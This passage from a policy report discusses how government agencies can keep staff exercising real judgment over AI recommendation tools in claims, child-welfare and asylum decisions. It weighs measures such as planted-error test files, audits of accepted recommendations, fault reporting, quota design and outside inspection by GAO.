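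Suppose an office gives each of its 40 officials two files a month, each with one planted error. If they catch half of the 80 errors, the office's true detection rate is probably within 11 percentage points of 50%. At 75 minutes a file, the test takes 100 hours of staff time a month. One official would see only 24 such files in a year, so her score could be wrong by 20 points in either direction. The results can help managers improve the work, but individual scores are too imprecise for ranking officials.

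The strongest objection to these tests is that staff learn to recognise them. They may notice that fictional claimants have tidy files, or warn each other about a particular case. The agency can make the tests harder to spot by adapting real mistakes, changing the files often and mixing easy errors with subtle ones. It should tell staff that the tests exist, since secret tests would damage trust.

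Even a test that nobody recognises may overstate vigilance, because people who know that tests are common may check more carefully than they would if the tool almost never failed. Comparing the test results with the audit of accepted recommendations would reveal this. Time spent on test files should count towards the quota, and the software must stop a test decision from producing a real letter or payment.

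### Asking for reasons when staff accept

The simplest way to make overriding a tool less burdensome is to require a shorter explanation. In the earlier example, cutting the explanation from ten minutes to two would lower the threshold for an override from 75 percent certainty that the tool is wrong to 55 percent.

An agency could also ask officials for a brief reason in a random tenth of cases, whether they accept or override the tool's recommendation. Officials should see this on screen before they decide. Accepting and overriding take the same effort in those cases, so the threshold for overriding falls to a 50 percent chance that the tool is wrong. If staff override the tool noticeably more often in those cases than in the rest, the usual rule of asking for reasons only for overrides is probably discouraging them.

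If staff take two minutes to give a reason for a decision, doing so for 100 of an office's 1,000 claims takes a little over three hours, while doing so for every claim takes about 33 hours. The question staff are asked should be hard to answer with a stock phrase. They could name the fact that most supports the decision and the page where they found it, so a reviewer can look it up. They may still copy an answer from the AI summary, so reviewers should check some of the reasons against the original documents.

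Skitka and colleagues found some support for holding people accountable for accuracy in experiments with flight tasks, but they did not test this kind of form, and its effect on claims staff remains uncertain.

### Letting staff report faults and stop using a tool

An official who distrusts a tool needs a safe way to act on her doubts. The agency could let her report an output as faulty and finish the case without the tool, without asking a supervisor. A named person would have to answer each report within a set time. After several confirmed faults of the same kind, the unit could stop using the tool for those cases until someone fixes it.

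Letting officials set the tool aside and report a fault works only if the quota allows for the extra time. An official who does so may need 80 minutes for a case instead of 60, so the agency should credit her with one and a third cases. Managers also have to promise that a mistaken report made in good faith will not count against her. Some staff may set aside a good tool because they dislike it or want the extra credit, which reviewers can detect by checking a sample of those cases. The agency still needs to audit the tool, because staff will miss some faults.

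Staff also need some influence over the targets. An agreement could require the agency to measure how long the checks take before raising a quota, share the results with staff representatives and try the new quota for a limited period. Agreements with such terms are hard to find. According to the Roosevelt Institute, 32 percent of American public administrators belong to a union, so most would need another way to be heard. Cunéo and colleagues consider dialogue with staff about technology important for improving AI-assisted work, but found that it was still "rarely practised" in France. They recommend more of it and want users to help evaluate what a tool has achieved.

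An agreement is effective only to the extent that it can be enforced, as the dispute over the US veterans' agency's union contracts shows. A union also represents staff, whose interests differ from those of claimants waiting for a decision, so it may seek a lower quota than proper checking requires. Published timings would help outsiders judge both the union's demands and the agency's.

### Inspection from outside

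An agency has reasons to present its own tool favourably, so someone else should be able to check what it says about the tool. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a framework for this in 2021, after consulting auditors, researchers, companies and civil liberties advocates. It groups its practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor of a claims tool could use these headings to ask who answers for mistakes, whether the records are reliable, how accurate the results are and whether anyone would notice if accuracy fell.

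In July 2026, GAO's chief scientist told Congress that VA and other agencies could use the framework when they choose and introduce AI systems. He also described an outside inspection by VA's inspector general, which found legal or procedural problems in almost all decisions and letters from the separate system that automates decisions for survivors of veterans. The problems were especially common in the notices that the law requires, and an override log could not have revealed a missing notice.

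Inspection does not guarantee that problems get fixed. Since 2021, GAO has made 43 recommendations about VA's disability programme, and 15 still needed work in July 2026. Inspectors also have many systems to cover, as VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 367 in December 2025.

An agency could regularly publish figures for each tool so that outsiders can help check whether staff are exercising judgment. These could include the number of recommendations, the share that staff overrode, the error rates in samples of both overrides and acceptances, and the share of decisions later reversed. The agency should also publish the production target and the average time per case. If it published only the override rate, managers might steer staff towards a rate that looked respectable. For small offices, the agency would have to combine several months of data to protect claimants' privacy.

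A claimant cannot learn from these totals what happened in her case. In Idaho and Arkansas, algorithms cut the home-care hours of disabled people, and Idaho at first refused to explain its software, which it considered a trade secret. Courts ruled against both programmes, but the Roosevelt Institute reports that the people who sued still understood little about why they had lost hours. Institutions therefore have to explain decisions to the individuals affected as well as publish totals.

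### Routine claims and grave decisions

| Measure | What it acts on | Main cost | Evidence | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time in the quota | Time to check | Fewer decisions a day | Indirect | Both |
| Speed judged with reversals | Rewards for rushing | Slow, incomplete figures | Indirect | Routine work |
| Official's own view first | Anchoring | Extra time; some good advice rejected | Several experiments, mixed results | Grave decisions |
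| Audit of acceptances | Errors that nobody sees | 30 to 230 reviewer hours a sample | Sound for measurement; effect on staff untested | Routine work |
| Files with known errors | Attention | About 100 staff hours a month in the example | Common in experiments, little from offices | Routine work |
| Reasons for acceptances | Extra effort of overriding | Two minutes a case | Indirect | A sample of routine cases; all grave ones |
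| Fault reports and suspension | Fear of blame and lost credit | Slower cases without the tool | Little | Both |
| Bargained targets | Managers' sole control of quotas | Slower changes | Few examples | Routine work |
| Outside inspection and publication | Agency's control of the evidence | Staff time | Inspectors find faults; later effects unclear | Both |

In high-volume routine work, an agency cannot decide every case twice, but it has enough cases to measure errors reliably. Sampling, test files and a realistic quota make sense there. Asking staff for an independent view before they see the tool's output is harder to justify when the tool is usually right, a mistake is easy to reverse and claimants need their money quickly.

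A council that makes 40 decisions a year about whether to remove a child from their family can learn little from statistics, because one mistake would change its error rate by 2.5 percentage points even if it reviewed every decision. It can instead give each case more time, have the social worker write down her own view before she sees any recommendation, and ask a colleague to read the original records. The harm a wrong decision can do justifies the extra hours.

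Asylum decisions are numerous and grave. A specialist could check every summary before an official uses it, as in the Home Office's pilot, but this could take more time than the summaries save. Officials took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary, and having one saved them 23 minutes. If a specialist needed even half of the 72 minutes to check a summary, the check would take longer than the time saved. Linking each statement to its place in the transcript would make checking faster, but it would not reveal what the summary had left out.
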